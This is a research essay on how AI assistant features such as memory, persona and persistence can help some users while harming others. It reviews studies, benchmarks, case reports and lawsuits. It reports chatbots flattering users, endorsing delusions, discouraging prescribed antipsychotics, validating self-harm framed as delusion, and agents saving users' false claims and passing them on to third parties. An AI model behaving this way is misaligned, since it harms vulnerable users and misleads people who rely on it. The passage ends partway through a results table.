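# AI assistant features that help some users and harm others, and whether safety rules should depend on the user's inferred state

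## What it means for a feature's benefit to turn into harm

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that converse in ordinary language and increasingly carry out tasks for users. Companies build them by adding features to a language model, such as memory of earlier chats, a choice of personality, round-the-clock availability, and permission to act without asking. A company or user can turn each of these features on, off or down without changing the underlying model. All of them help many people, and all of them appear in complaints about harm. The people who write safety rules can either give everyone the same features or vary them according to what the assistant knows or guesses about the user, such as age or signs of distress.

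Memory is an example of why the choice is hard. Without it, a patient with a long illness has to explain their history again in every session. CareCall, a South Korean voice chatbot that phones socially isolated adults once a week, originally had this problem. In a later version, a language model summarises each call under five headings (health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets), and the system uses the summary in the next call, so the chatbot can ask about a complaint the person mentioned earlier. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared 66 people who used the version with memory and 81 who used the one without, and found that those with memory disclosed more about their health.

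*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in treatment for a first episode of psychosis. He spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which repeatedly endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip his medication. He and his clinicians drew up a safety plan that included deleting the chat history and turning memory off. With memory on, a belief that the chatbot endorsed on Monday can influence its reply on Tuesday. We cannot tell from the case report how much the memory feature contributed.

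### The four features

Memory is information about the user that an assistant keeps from one session and uses in later ones. Users don't have to ask for it. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), ChatGPT builds a long-term profile in the background from ordinary dialogue. Persona customisation lets the user, or the company deploying the assistant, set its name, tone, character or role. Persistence means the interaction has no natural end. A single conversation can run for days, the assistant is available at any hour, and some assistants, such as CareCall, make contact first. An assistant can be persistent without having memory if the user never closes the chat. Agentic autonomy is permission to take actions, such as sending messages or running code, without a person approving each step. OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT, around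 the start of October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Much of the worry about these features concerns how they combine with sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts warrant. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace sycophancy to training. Developers train models towards replies that people rate highly, and this favours agreement because people like to hear that they are right. The user's belief and the chatbot's agreement can then reinforce each other, and a feature such as memory or persistence gives this loop more time to run. In theory, this can happen even to users who are neither ill nor irrational. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes,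 and still found spirals into false confidence. Forcing the simulated chatbot to stick to facts made the spirals less common but did not eliminate them.

### Reversal and mere difference in degree

A reversal occurs when a feature leaves one group of users better off than they would be without it and another group worse off. Nearly every feature helps some people more than others, and that alone is not very troubling. In medical statistics, Gail and Simon (*Biometrics*, 1985) called an interaction "qualitative" or "crossover" when one treatment is better for some patients and the alternative is better for others. An interaction is "quantitative" or "non-crossover" when the effect varies in size but not in direction. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) gives a quantitative example from a large meta-analysis, in which tamoxifen helped women with two types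 of early breast cancer but helped those with one type more.

In symbols, let the effect for group *g* be

effect(*g*) = average outcome with the feature on − average outcome with it off.

A feature's effect reverses between groups A and B if effect(A) > 0 and effect(B) < 0. The sign matters because differences in the size of an effect depend partly on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a feature halves the risk of some bad outcome, from 20% to 10% in one group and from 4% to 2% in another. The reduction is five times as large for the first group in percentage points, but the same for both groups as a ratio. White and Elbourne point out that changing the scale can usually remove a quantitative interaction, where effects differ only in size, but never a qualitative one, where they differ in sign.

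The definition also requires the benefit and the harm to affect the same outcome. Some CareCall users talked more about their health and also worried about privacy. This does not count as a reversal because it is a trade-off between two outcomes, which can occur within one typical user.

Cancer medicine provides a clear, real example. The IPASS trial compared the drug gefitinib with standard chemotherapy in about 1,200 lung cancer patients in East Asia. Overall, patients on gefitinib had about a 26% lower risk of disease progression or death at any given time. *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Elderly Patients* gives the results by whether the tumour carried a particular mutation. Among patients with the mutation, 71.2% of tumours responded to gefitinib and 47.3% to chemotherapy. Among those without it, the figures were 1.1% and 23.5%, and the disease progressed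 sooner on gefitinib. A doctor who went by the average would have given patients without the mutation the worse drug. The researchers nearly missed how sharp the split was because, as *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials* records, only 437 patients had a usable tumour sample.

The same thing can happen with an assistant. Suppose a feature is worth +1 to 95% of users and −10 to the other 5%, on some common scale of wellbeing. The average effect is

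0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.95 − 0.50 = +0.45.

A trial that reports only averages will show that this feature is beneficial. A satisfaction survey would make it look even better, since 19 users in 20 gain. The average also depends on which users are included. If the trial screens out people with a psychiatric history, and those people are the 5%, the average will be +1. In a companion app where a fifth of the users are vulnerable, it would be −1.2. The average is zero when one user in eleven is vulnerable. This arithmetic does not settle what a company should do about the 5%.

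### State, trait and context

The users a feature helps may differ from those it harms in their state, meaning a condition that changes over time, such as mania, loneliness or fatigue. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who had used AI "reliably at home and within the workplace for several years". He became manic after heavy use of psilocybin and other drugs. In a long conversation, ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the hospital had prescribed. He later described the exchange as never-ending, because the computer can always reply. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are more likely than the chatbot to have made him worse, and they call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.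 If it did contribute, its persistence, which had been harmless to him for years, became harmful within about a week.

A user trait, such as age, expertise or a diagnosis, lasts longer. The best example comes from a randomised trial in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave some of 640 small-business owners an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave the rest business guides. The assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. In the published version of the paper, owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while strong performers may have gained over 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the weaker group more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and buying advertising.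 One of the researchers, David Holtz, told Columbia Business School that users need some expertise to get the most out of the advice.

Deployment context is where and why someone uses the assistant. A change in context can turn a feature's benefit into harm even when the user stays the same. Remembering a user's eating disorder is useful when they want a meal plan, but may do damage if it influences the draft of a job application. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memory, calls this kind of failure cross-domain leakage.

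In practice the categories blur, partly because an assistant's memory can record a temporary problem as a trait. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found that people treat a health question to ChatGPT as a passing consultation, while the memory system stores it as a lasting entry in their profile.

### What would count as evidence

To show a reversal, researchers would ideally switch the feature on for some people and off for others at random, and measure the effect separately in each group of interest. They should name the groups beforehand, because checking 20 irrelevant groupings at the usual 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. For this reason, *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* treats differences that nobody predicted as hypotheses for the next study. Researchers also have to test the difference between groups directly,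 as *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* recommends. A significant benefit among calm users and no significant effect among distressed ones proves little, because the second group may have been too small. Even a significant difference isn't a reversal unless the feature helps one group and harms the other, and the common tests for that are weak, according to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*.

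Ordinary trials will miss moderate harms to small groups. Suppose that wellbeing varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. In the 95%/5% example, they need roughly 8,000 people with the feature and 8,000 without it to detect the average effect of +0.45. Each arm would then contain about 400 vulnerable users. Detecting an effect of −10 takes only 16 per arm, so researchers who analyze the vulnerable users separately would easily find the harm. If the harm were −1 instead, a trial just large enough to detect the average effect would contain fewer than 100 vulnerable users per arm, and detecting their loss would take about 1,600 per arm.

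Sorting users into groups introduces errors. A test can flag people who lack a condition (false positives) and miss people who have it (false negatives). Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, specificity is the share of people without it whom the test doesn't flag, and precision is the share of flagged people who have it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used a language model to identify users' messages that endorsed a delusion. Its precision was 0.67 and its sensitivity 0.80, so a third of the flagged messages were false positives and the model missed a fifth of the messages that did endorse a delusion. Errors like these put users in the wrong group, which makes a reversal look smaller than it is.

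The Kenyan trial meets this standard fairly well. Otis and colleagues randomised access to the assistant, registered the split between strong and weak performers in advance, and tested the difference directly (0.27 standard deviations, p = 0.013). In their 2024 analysis, the loss among weak performers was clear (p = 0.007), but the gain among strong ones was less certain (p = 0.07). Earlier experiments had mostly found the opposite pattern, with weaker workers gaining most, so a replication would be very useful. The trial tested access to a whole assistant, so it can't isolate the effects of memory or persona.

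CareCall's memory was associated with more disclosure. In a separate quasi-experiment with 84 people, *The Impact of Memorization Capability on User's Privacy Disclosure Behavior* (Yang, 2025) found that a health chatbot's memory made them less willing to disclose. These results don't establish that memory's benefit turns into harm, because the two studies differ in their users, tasks and measures, and any of those differences could explain the contrast.

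A worse problem with anecdotes is that they lack a comparison. A support group called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by early 2026, but that count comes with no figure for similar people who used the same features and were fine, or who would have become ill anyway. Mehta and colleagues note that television and radio have long shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. They also say it would be unethical to run the decisive experiment, which would manipulate how a chatbot behaves towards people at risk. Switching a feature off at random for people who already use it might be easier to defend, but it would miss any harm already done.

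Lawsuits add detail, some of it eventually under oath, but plaintiffs choose the cases and the facts. In the suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in 2025, the law firm Hagens Berman alleges that ChatGPT's memory built on his delusions and that sycophancy deepened them. The firm does not try to separate the effects of memory and sycophancy, and a court need not do so to find OpenAI liable. The record is also incomplete, since Fortune (2025) reported that the publicly available chats show no specific conversations about the killings. Jacob Irwin's complaint, published by Tech Justice Law (2025), is one side's account of one man, but it comes closer to describing a benefit that turned into harm. Irwin alleges that he used ChatGPT productively for work, at 10 to 20 messages a day, before the events he is suing over.

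Benchmarks do make comparisons, but only between replies. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a model rate the safety of identical health and financial advice with and without a profile of the user. The advice scored 5 out of 7 for a generic user and 3 for a highly vulnerable one, so a test that ignores the user can miss much of the risk. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) paired each delusional conversation with a matched one without the delusion. A model that recognised the risk and intervened when a user expressed plain distress validated self-harm when the user framed it as part of a delusion. Yet the profiles in the first study were hypothetical and the users in the second were synthetic, so neither study could measure whether anyone ended up better or worse off. Tests that use short scripted chats are also limited because, as Dohnány and colleagues point out,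 some real conversations go on for days.

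## Memory: continuity for one user, reinforced error for another

Memory is the easiest of the four features to study, because in most assistants it is just text added to the prompt. Researchers can add the text, omit it or swap it for another user's, and compare the replies. Partly for that reason, they know far more about how memory changes replies than about how it affects users.

### How a remark ends up in a later prompt

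A language model does not by itself retain anything from one chat to the next. An assistant with memory gets round this by keeping notes. During a chat, or when it ends, the system extracts short statements that may be useful later, such as the fact that the user is vegetarian. *PersistBench* writes these notes as a set:

*M* = {*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ}

When the user opens a new chat and types a query *q*, the assistant joins the notes and the query into one prompt,

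*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*],

where ‖ means that one text follows the other, and the model writes its reply from *p*. In the simplest arrangement, which many deployed assistants use, the whole set goes in every time, whatever the query. Somebody who asks for help with a cover letter also sends the model their diet and their divorce, and the model has to work out which of it matters.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied what goes into these notes using records that eighty regular ChatGPT users had requested under EU data protection law and donated. ChatGPT saved memories with an internal tool called "bio". Its use appears in the logs, so the researchers could match each of 2,050 entries to the message that triggered it. In conversations that produced any entries, about one message in eleven did so. Only 4% of the entries followed a message containing words like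 "remember" or "store". ChatGPT initiated the other 96% itself. The word search would miss some indirect requests, but probably too few to change the overall result.

A language model acting as judge rated 77% of the entries as things the user had said, word for word or in paraphrase, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the entry read "User likes Nirvana." That inference does little harm, but an assistant could similarly infer a diagnosis from a question about antidepressants.

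Of the entries, 52% contained psychological information. Most of these recorded what the user wanted, and only 14% of them recorded an emotion, which fits OpenAI's stated preference for lasting details. OpenAI also says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks, yet 35% of the participants had health information stored in memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, an audit of around 180,000 ChatGPT conversations from India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, found that memory disproportionately keeps diagnostic details when it condenses long chats, so a user's profile can be more medical than the conversations it came from.

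### What users gain

The best evidence of a benefit comes from CareCall's phone calls. Jo and colleagues analysed 1,252 calls to 147 people over each person's first ten weeks. People gave details about their health in 59.4% of the calls with memory and 26.9% of those without it, and details about their treatment in 31.8% and 13.5%. They also expressed appreciation more often with memory (87.7% against 49.9%).

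The transcripts suggest why. The version without memory asked a woman whether she exercised regularly, although she had already told it about her leg pain. She sighed and said she couldn't even walk. The version with memory asked a man about the insomnia he had mentioned two calls earlier, and he said he had taken sleeping pills for over 30 years because of an old trauma. Local officials monitored the calls and contacted people who seemed to be in trouble, so a detail like this could lead to help.

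The true effect is probably smaller than these figures imply. Jo and colleagues didn't assign people at random, but compared districts without memory in spring 2022 with different districts that had it in autumn 2022. They also dropped 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot had never referred back to anything they had said. CareCall's memory prioritized health problems, so the remaining memory group probably had more health problems to discuss, and the other group wasn't filtered this way. Within the memory group, each further reference to an earlier call was associated with 7.7% more detail per call. Memory would produce that pattern, but so would people getting used to the calls.

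Some of the gain also came at the expense of other subjects, because each call was limited to 15 exchanges and health took up more of them. The share of calls in which people mentioned their sleep fell from 50% to 33.3%, and detail about physical activity fell by about half. Part of the drop in mentions of sleep is due to how the researchers categorised remarks, since they counted those about insomnia and sleeping pills as health or treatment.

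Nine users gave interviews, and their reactions differed sharply. A 76-year-old man had answered mostly yes or no until the chatbot began asking whether he was still taking his pills, and then he began to give more detail. A 65-year-old man avoided its question about which blood pressure medication he took by saying he was doing alright, but he had been impressed when it asked how his clinic visit had gone. Memory seems to have made the first man more willing to talk about his health, and the second sometimes more willing and sometimes less. That is what a reversal would look like, although these are a few people's recollections and nobody measured the effect for each person. They fit Yang's finding that people who held back from that health chatbot did so mainly because they saw more risk, not because they saw less benefit.

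PersistBench measures the benefit more narrowly, with 100 queries that a model can answer well only by using stored facts, and most require several. Counting partial use as failure, the median failure rate across 18 models was 16.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2% and Llama 4 Maverick on 59%. Good models can therefore nearly always use stored facts when they should, but the test doesn't measure whether this leaves the person better off.

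### Stored facts in the wrong place, and stored beliefs treated as true

The other 400 samples in PersistBench test for harm. Half test the cross-domain leakage described earlier, and half test memory-induced sycophancy, in which the model defers to a belief stored in memory even though the query calls for a neutral answer.

PersistBench selected these samples to provoke failure. A language model wrote a set of memories and a query, three target models replied, and a judge model scored how badly the memories had distorted the replies. A search algorithm then produced variations on the most damaging candidates. The best of these were then tested on three models not used in the search, and human reviewers checked that the remaining samples were realistic.

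The median failure rates on these samples were 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. A sample counted as failed if any of its three replies failed. Under this rule, a model that fails 53% of samples fails on between 22% and 53% of single replies, and the rate is 22% if all the samples are equally hard. These rates don't measure how often memory distorts ordinary chats.

Comparisons between models on the same samples are more informative. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of the leakage samples and 59% of the sycophancy samples, while Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode failed on 91% and 100%. GPT-4o leaked on only 13% of samples, but it behaved roughly like a model that ignores memory, failing on 53% of the queries where memory would have helped. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked on 18% and missed helpful memories on only 2%, so developers can reduce leakage a good deal without making memory useless. Sycophancy looks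 harder to reduce, since the same model failed on 87.5% of those samples. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then took ten situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all cases where commenters had agreed that they had. Five models gave advice on each situation, with and without information about one of the students. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

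Giving the model a memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised agreement by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a baseline of 30%, and by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4, from 36%. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The full chat logs had much smaller effects on Gemini and Claude, at 12 and 2 points respectively.

Jain and colleagues suspect that the problem comes partly from the instruction to personalise that accompanies the profile. If they are right, a company could reduce the harm by changing one paragraph of its prompt, without deleting any stored facts. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more agreeable after reading transcripts that had nothing to do with the student, so a long context alone can have an effect. The participants were all students, and the researchers had to build their own memory profiles because companies do not offer their memory systems to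 outside developers. Despite these limits, the study makes it hard to attribute the whole problem to PersistBench's choice of samples.

### When an agent writes the error down itself

PersistBench supplies notes that are already written, but in practice the assistant writes them and can introduce errors. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called PASB that covers this step. It uses personal agents, which are assistants that keep their own files and carry out tasks. In each of its 1,600 tasks, a simulated user makes a false or one-sided claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wipe the conversation but keep the agent's files, open a new chat and ask three neutral questions. The first chat can therefore affect the answers only through those files.

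In one task, the user insists that discarding belongings is never right and recommends cataloguing and keeping everything, a method they call Sentimental Archiving. The agent records this as the user's preference. In the second chat, the user asks for a short decluttering guide for new clients and doesn't mention the method. The agent's guide tells the clients to catalogue every item, so the bad advice reaches people who have never spoken to the agent.

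Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, the later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Part of this gap may be selection, since an agent that finds a claim persuasive is more likely to save it and would perhaps repeat it anyway. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap shrank only slightly, to 28.4 percentage points.

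Whether an agent saved a claim depended heavily on how the user worded it. Under Hermes-Agent, agents saved 23% of the claims that users presented as personal opinions and 74% of those presented as a note the user had written. In 38.8% of runs, the saved version gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording a passing opinion as settled background, and in 25% it no longer indicated that the claim came from the user.

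PASB includes several models from late 2026, most of which do much better than their predecessors. The table shows the share of runs in which later answers relied on the claim, whether or not the agent had saved it.

| Older model → newer model | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6 Sol | 71% → 15% | 53% → 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro → DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73% → 16% | 56% → 10% |
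| GLM-5.1 → GLM-5.3 | 70% → 24% | 21% → 22% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 → MiniMax-M3 | 37% → 35% | 76% → 36% |

The newer models challenge the claim more often and save it less often. They failed 40.8% of the time when the claim was saved and 16.8% when it was not. The older models' rates were 75.9% and 47.3%. Mao and colleagues emphasise that the ratio between the two rates has grown from 1.6 to 2.4, and conclude that the remaining risk is moving into memory. In percentage points, however, the gap has narrowed slightly, from about 29 to 24. It is safer to conclude that newer models make far fewer of these errors overall, and that a saved claim still adds about as much risk as it used to.

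### What turns the benefit into harm

Three obvious factors could determine whether memory helps or harms a user: whether the stored fact is relevant to the query, whether it is true, and what state the user was in when the assistant stored it.

Most leakage comes from memories that resemble the query without bearing on it. When PersistBench swapped memories at random between samples, leakage failures fell by a factor of between 2 and 12. A fact with no connection to the query is therefore fairly safe, because the model tends to ignore it. Two common causes of leakage were a broad theme that linked unrelated parts of the user's life and a phrase that appeared in both the memory and the query.

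Saved claims lead to more sycophancy when they are relevant to the user's question. In PASB, they caused failure in 43.4% of runs when the later questions were about a different domain, and in over 70% when the domain was the same. A false belief about money does most harm when the user asks about money, which is also when the assistant ought to consult what it knows about the user's finances.

Truth is the better explanation there, but a note can describe a user accurately and still be a poor guide to the task, as with "The user believes that throwing things away is always wrong" when the task is tidying a room. An assistant could respect that preference in the user's own home and still give clients the standard advice. The problem arises when the note omits "the user believes". In PASB, the agent's later answers agreed with the claim most often when its notes had already presented the claim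 as more than the user's belief.

More accurate notes would not solve this by themselves. Jain and colleagues also had two models explain American political issues, and asked the students to rate how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the models a student's chats made no difference to the ratings on average. But the more accurately a model inferred a student's politics, the more its explanations leaned that way. For students whose views it inferred very accurately, the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

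The evidence on the user's state is the thinnest. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One woman was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days before. Another user asked for an iced drink to cool down, and the companion reminded them to avoid cold things. Both memories were accurate when they were stored. The same users valued memory at other times. The woman singing karaoke, for example, liked it when her companion asked whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried.

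In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested a more serious version of this problem in simulation. They built artificial users from the donated chat histories of 22 people and ran each through 60 sessions with an assistant that had memory and was based on Gemma 4 31B. Halfway through, some of the simulated users had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety, and the researchers varied how the recovery went. After a crisis, the assistant's advice suited the user's current condition less well than it did in matched periods without a crisis. The main problem was that it recommended next steps too early, most often when recovery had stalled. It rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it frequently left out the follow-up that clinicians would expect.

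Every version of the assistant had memory, so we cannot tell from these simulations whether memory made the timing worse. They do show that an assistant can have a record of a crisis and still not follow it up properly. Nobody seems to have run the more direct experiment of comparing the later harm from entries stored while a person was unwell with the harm from entries stored after they recovered.

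My best guess from these studies is that a belief someone voices during a manic episode is more likely than usual to be false, and that the person may disown it within weeks while the entry stays in the assistant's memory. If so, the user's state at the time of storage matters mainly because it predicts that the entry will be wrong later. The state would be a reason to treat the entry as provisional, not a separate cause of harm.

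Whether memory helps a given person overall depends on the mix of what is on file and what they ask. Suppose that stored facts improve a share *h* of a user's replies and distort a share *d*, and that a distorted reply does *L* times as much harm as an improved one does good. The net effect is then proportional to

*h* − *d* × *L*.

With *h* at 10% and *d* at 1%, memory is worth having unless *L* exceeds 10. For someone who mainly wants recipes, a distortion does little harm. For someone with a fixed false belief about their medication, *d* could be higher and *L* very large. Memory could therefore help the first user and harm the second, but no study has measured *h* and *d* for real users of either kind. The evidence so far shows that memory helps with some stored facts and harms with others. It is plausible but unproven that it also helps some groups of people and harms others.

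### What the remedies give up

A company that wants the benefit of memory without the harm can change which memories the model sees, how they are presented, or what gets stored. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried the mildest change. They kept every memory in the prompt but sorted the list under headings such as health, finance and employment, and let the sorting model add other headings. The other remedies in the table below come from PersistBench and withhold some of the memories. The table shows average failure rates on PersistBench's samples before and after each change, except where it gives only the difference.

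| Remedy | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort memories by domain (Hannoon and colleagues) | down 8.8 points | 96.5% → about 95% | 23.3% → 20.7% |
| Show only memories worded similarly to the query (PersistBench) | 50% → 0% | 88% → 14% | 20% → 97% |
| Let a second model choose which memories to show (PersistBench) | 50% → 31% | almost unchanged | 19% → 27% |

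Sorting memories by domain seems to offer the best trade-off, because it reduces leakage and also helps the model find the right memory. The gain is modest, though, and models still leaked on roughly half of these deliberately hard samples. The samples also contained at most 16 memories, while a real user may accumulate hundreds. Sorting works badly for facts that belong in several domains, such as a user's diabetes, which is a health fact but also matters when planning a trip or a dinner.

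Filtering memories by their similarity to the query removes nearly all of them, helpful and harmful, because many harmful memories resemble the query just as helpful ones do. Even at a looser threshold, Hannoon and colleagues found that the method raised the rate of failure to use helpful memories from 23.3% to 71.3%.

Neither sorting nor a second model reduces sycophancy much. This may be because the problem is a belief that the model treats as fact, and such a belief is usually in the right domain and looks relevant. Instructions can address this more directly. PersistBench's most successful prompt told models to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's opinions as fact. It balanced safety and usefulness better than telling models to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary.

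Mao and colleagues tested several ways to deal with a false claim, using the model MiniMax-M3. When the simulated user took the claim back in conversation, the failure rate on later questions in the same domain fell from 36.3% to 33.6% under Hermes-Agent. It fell to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, and to 27.8% when the agent was told to treat every note as unverified. The results under OpenClaw were similar. The last remedy is easy to apply, but presumably it also makes the agent doubt true notes, such as one about an allergy, and PASB does not measure this effect.

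Prevention worked about as well as correction. A strong instruction not to save the claim cut the save rate under Hermes-Agent from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. The drop in saving explains only part of this improvement. For this model, a saved claim raises the failure rate by about 23 points, so reducing the save rate by 8.6 percentage points should lower overall failure by only about 2 points, not 6. The instruction probably also made the agent more sceptical of the claim. Editing raises a similar puzzle, since about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two rounds. Better answers after a user asks an agent to forget something therefore don't show that the note is gone.

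Expiry is the natural remedy for notes that are no longer true, and it is technically easy for assistants that store memories as text. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a developer can revise, date or delete a single record in such a store, whereas what a model learns in training is spread across its weights and is much harder to find and remove. CareCall already does a version of this by removing the entry about regular clinic visits when someone reports that treatment for a leg problem has finished.

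A fixed time limit would be cruder, and none of these studies tested one. It would suit a record of low mood, which may be out of date in two days, but not a record of chronic illness. Some CareCall users disliked repeated questions about conditions that would never improve. One 86-year-old woman kept telling the chatbot that she was too old to get better. She needed it to keep her back problem on record and stop asking about it. If the entry expired, the chatbot would go back to general questions about her health, which users of the version without memory found frustrating too. Expiry after a crisis would also remove the information an assistant needs to follow up, unless the company keeps a separate record for safety.

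The interviews by Guo and colleagues suggest a finer control, with separate permissions for keeping a fact, using it, and mentioning it. The researchers turned this idea into a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before replying, the model checks whether a memory is still valid, whether the user has closed the topic, whether the memory adds anything, whether the present moment justifies using it, and how much of it to use. The model then ignores the memory, uses it silently, mentions it, or asks first. In 400 comparisons, two judge models preferred the replies with Reconsider by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The improvement was not statistically clear for the GPT and Claude models, and no human users have rated the replies.

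Users often want to see and correct what the assistant has stored about them. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees wanted it to ask before each use, while others cared more about inspecting and deleting entries. Such controls protect privacy and let users fix plain mistakes like the Nirvana entry. They take some effort to use, since ChatGPT writes nearly all the entries unprompted and the user has to look for them. They are also least effective against the most serious harm, because someone who holds a false belief will see nothing to correct in an entry that records it.

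## Persona customisation: chosen warmth, character and role

The assistant can disagree with a false belief that stays in memory. How readily it does so depends partly on its persona.

### Where a persona comes from

A company sets the default persona in training. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude using a long description of the character it wants, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Open Character Training* (2025) found that such training strengthened the wanted traits and weakened opposing ones, and that models which started out different ended up with similar personas.

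Businesses that build products on a model (Anthropic calls them operators) can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message. The same model can then act as a bank's help desk in one product and a fictional vampire in another.

Users can also choose from a menu of ChatGPT presets, including Friendly, Candid, Efficient and Cynical. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reported that separate settings for warmth and enthusiasm arrived in December 2025. OpenAI says that a preset affects how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. The chosen preset applies to every chat, including existing ones, until the user changes it.

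Finally, a user can set up a role within a chat. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes how people on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, write a paragraph about a character's personality and then edit any reply that doesn't fit. Users think of this as training the bot. It probably works because the model continues from the edited text. If so, the effect ends with the chat.

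These layers can conflict, so companies rank them. In OpenAI's scheme, a user who asks for a "roast" should generally get one, because the request outranks the default policy against abuse, but no request outranks the hard safety limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds that customisation in ChatGPT should never override any principle above the lowest level, "guideline", so in theory a user can change the assistant's manner without affecting its safety.

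### Tone, character and relationship

"Persona" covers at least three things that could help or harm for different reasons. One is tone, which is how a reply sounds. In one of OpenAI's sample questions, someone's message has been read but not answered for an hour, and they wonder if they are overthinking it. The Efficient reply begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly reply is that they probably are, "but that's not a moral failing". The two replies give roughly the same information.

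Character is a stable set of traits and attitudes, such as the sarcasm of the Cynical preset or the arrogance of a fictional detective. The claimed relationship is the role the assistant presents itself as having toward the user, such as tutor, friend or husband. Warmth can vary independently of this relationship, so an assistant can sound warm without claiming to love anyone, or be curt while simulating a husband.

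A warm tone could do harm if it makes the model less willing to contradict people. A character could do harm if attitudes that are fun in a story carry over into medical advice. A claimed relationship mostly changes how the user responds to the model, since they may forgive a partner's mistakes or feel guilty about ignoring a partner. The evidence on tone is much better than the evidence on character or relationships.

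### What warmth training does to accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether a company can change a model's style without changing its substance. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned five existing models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o), training them a little further on the rewritten conversations. Human raters found the fine-tuned versions warmer than the originals.

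Both versions of each model then answered questions on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The conspiracy theory test had 125 questions and the others had 500 each. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.4 points, and errors rose by about 60% relative to each test's starting rate. The range given in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is higher than any of these averages.

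To see whether the user's state mattered, the researchers added a sentence or two to each question. In these, the user might say they had been feeling down about everything lately, or that they thought the Earth was flat. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

| Added to the question | Extra errors from warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
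| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (average of happiness, sadness and anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

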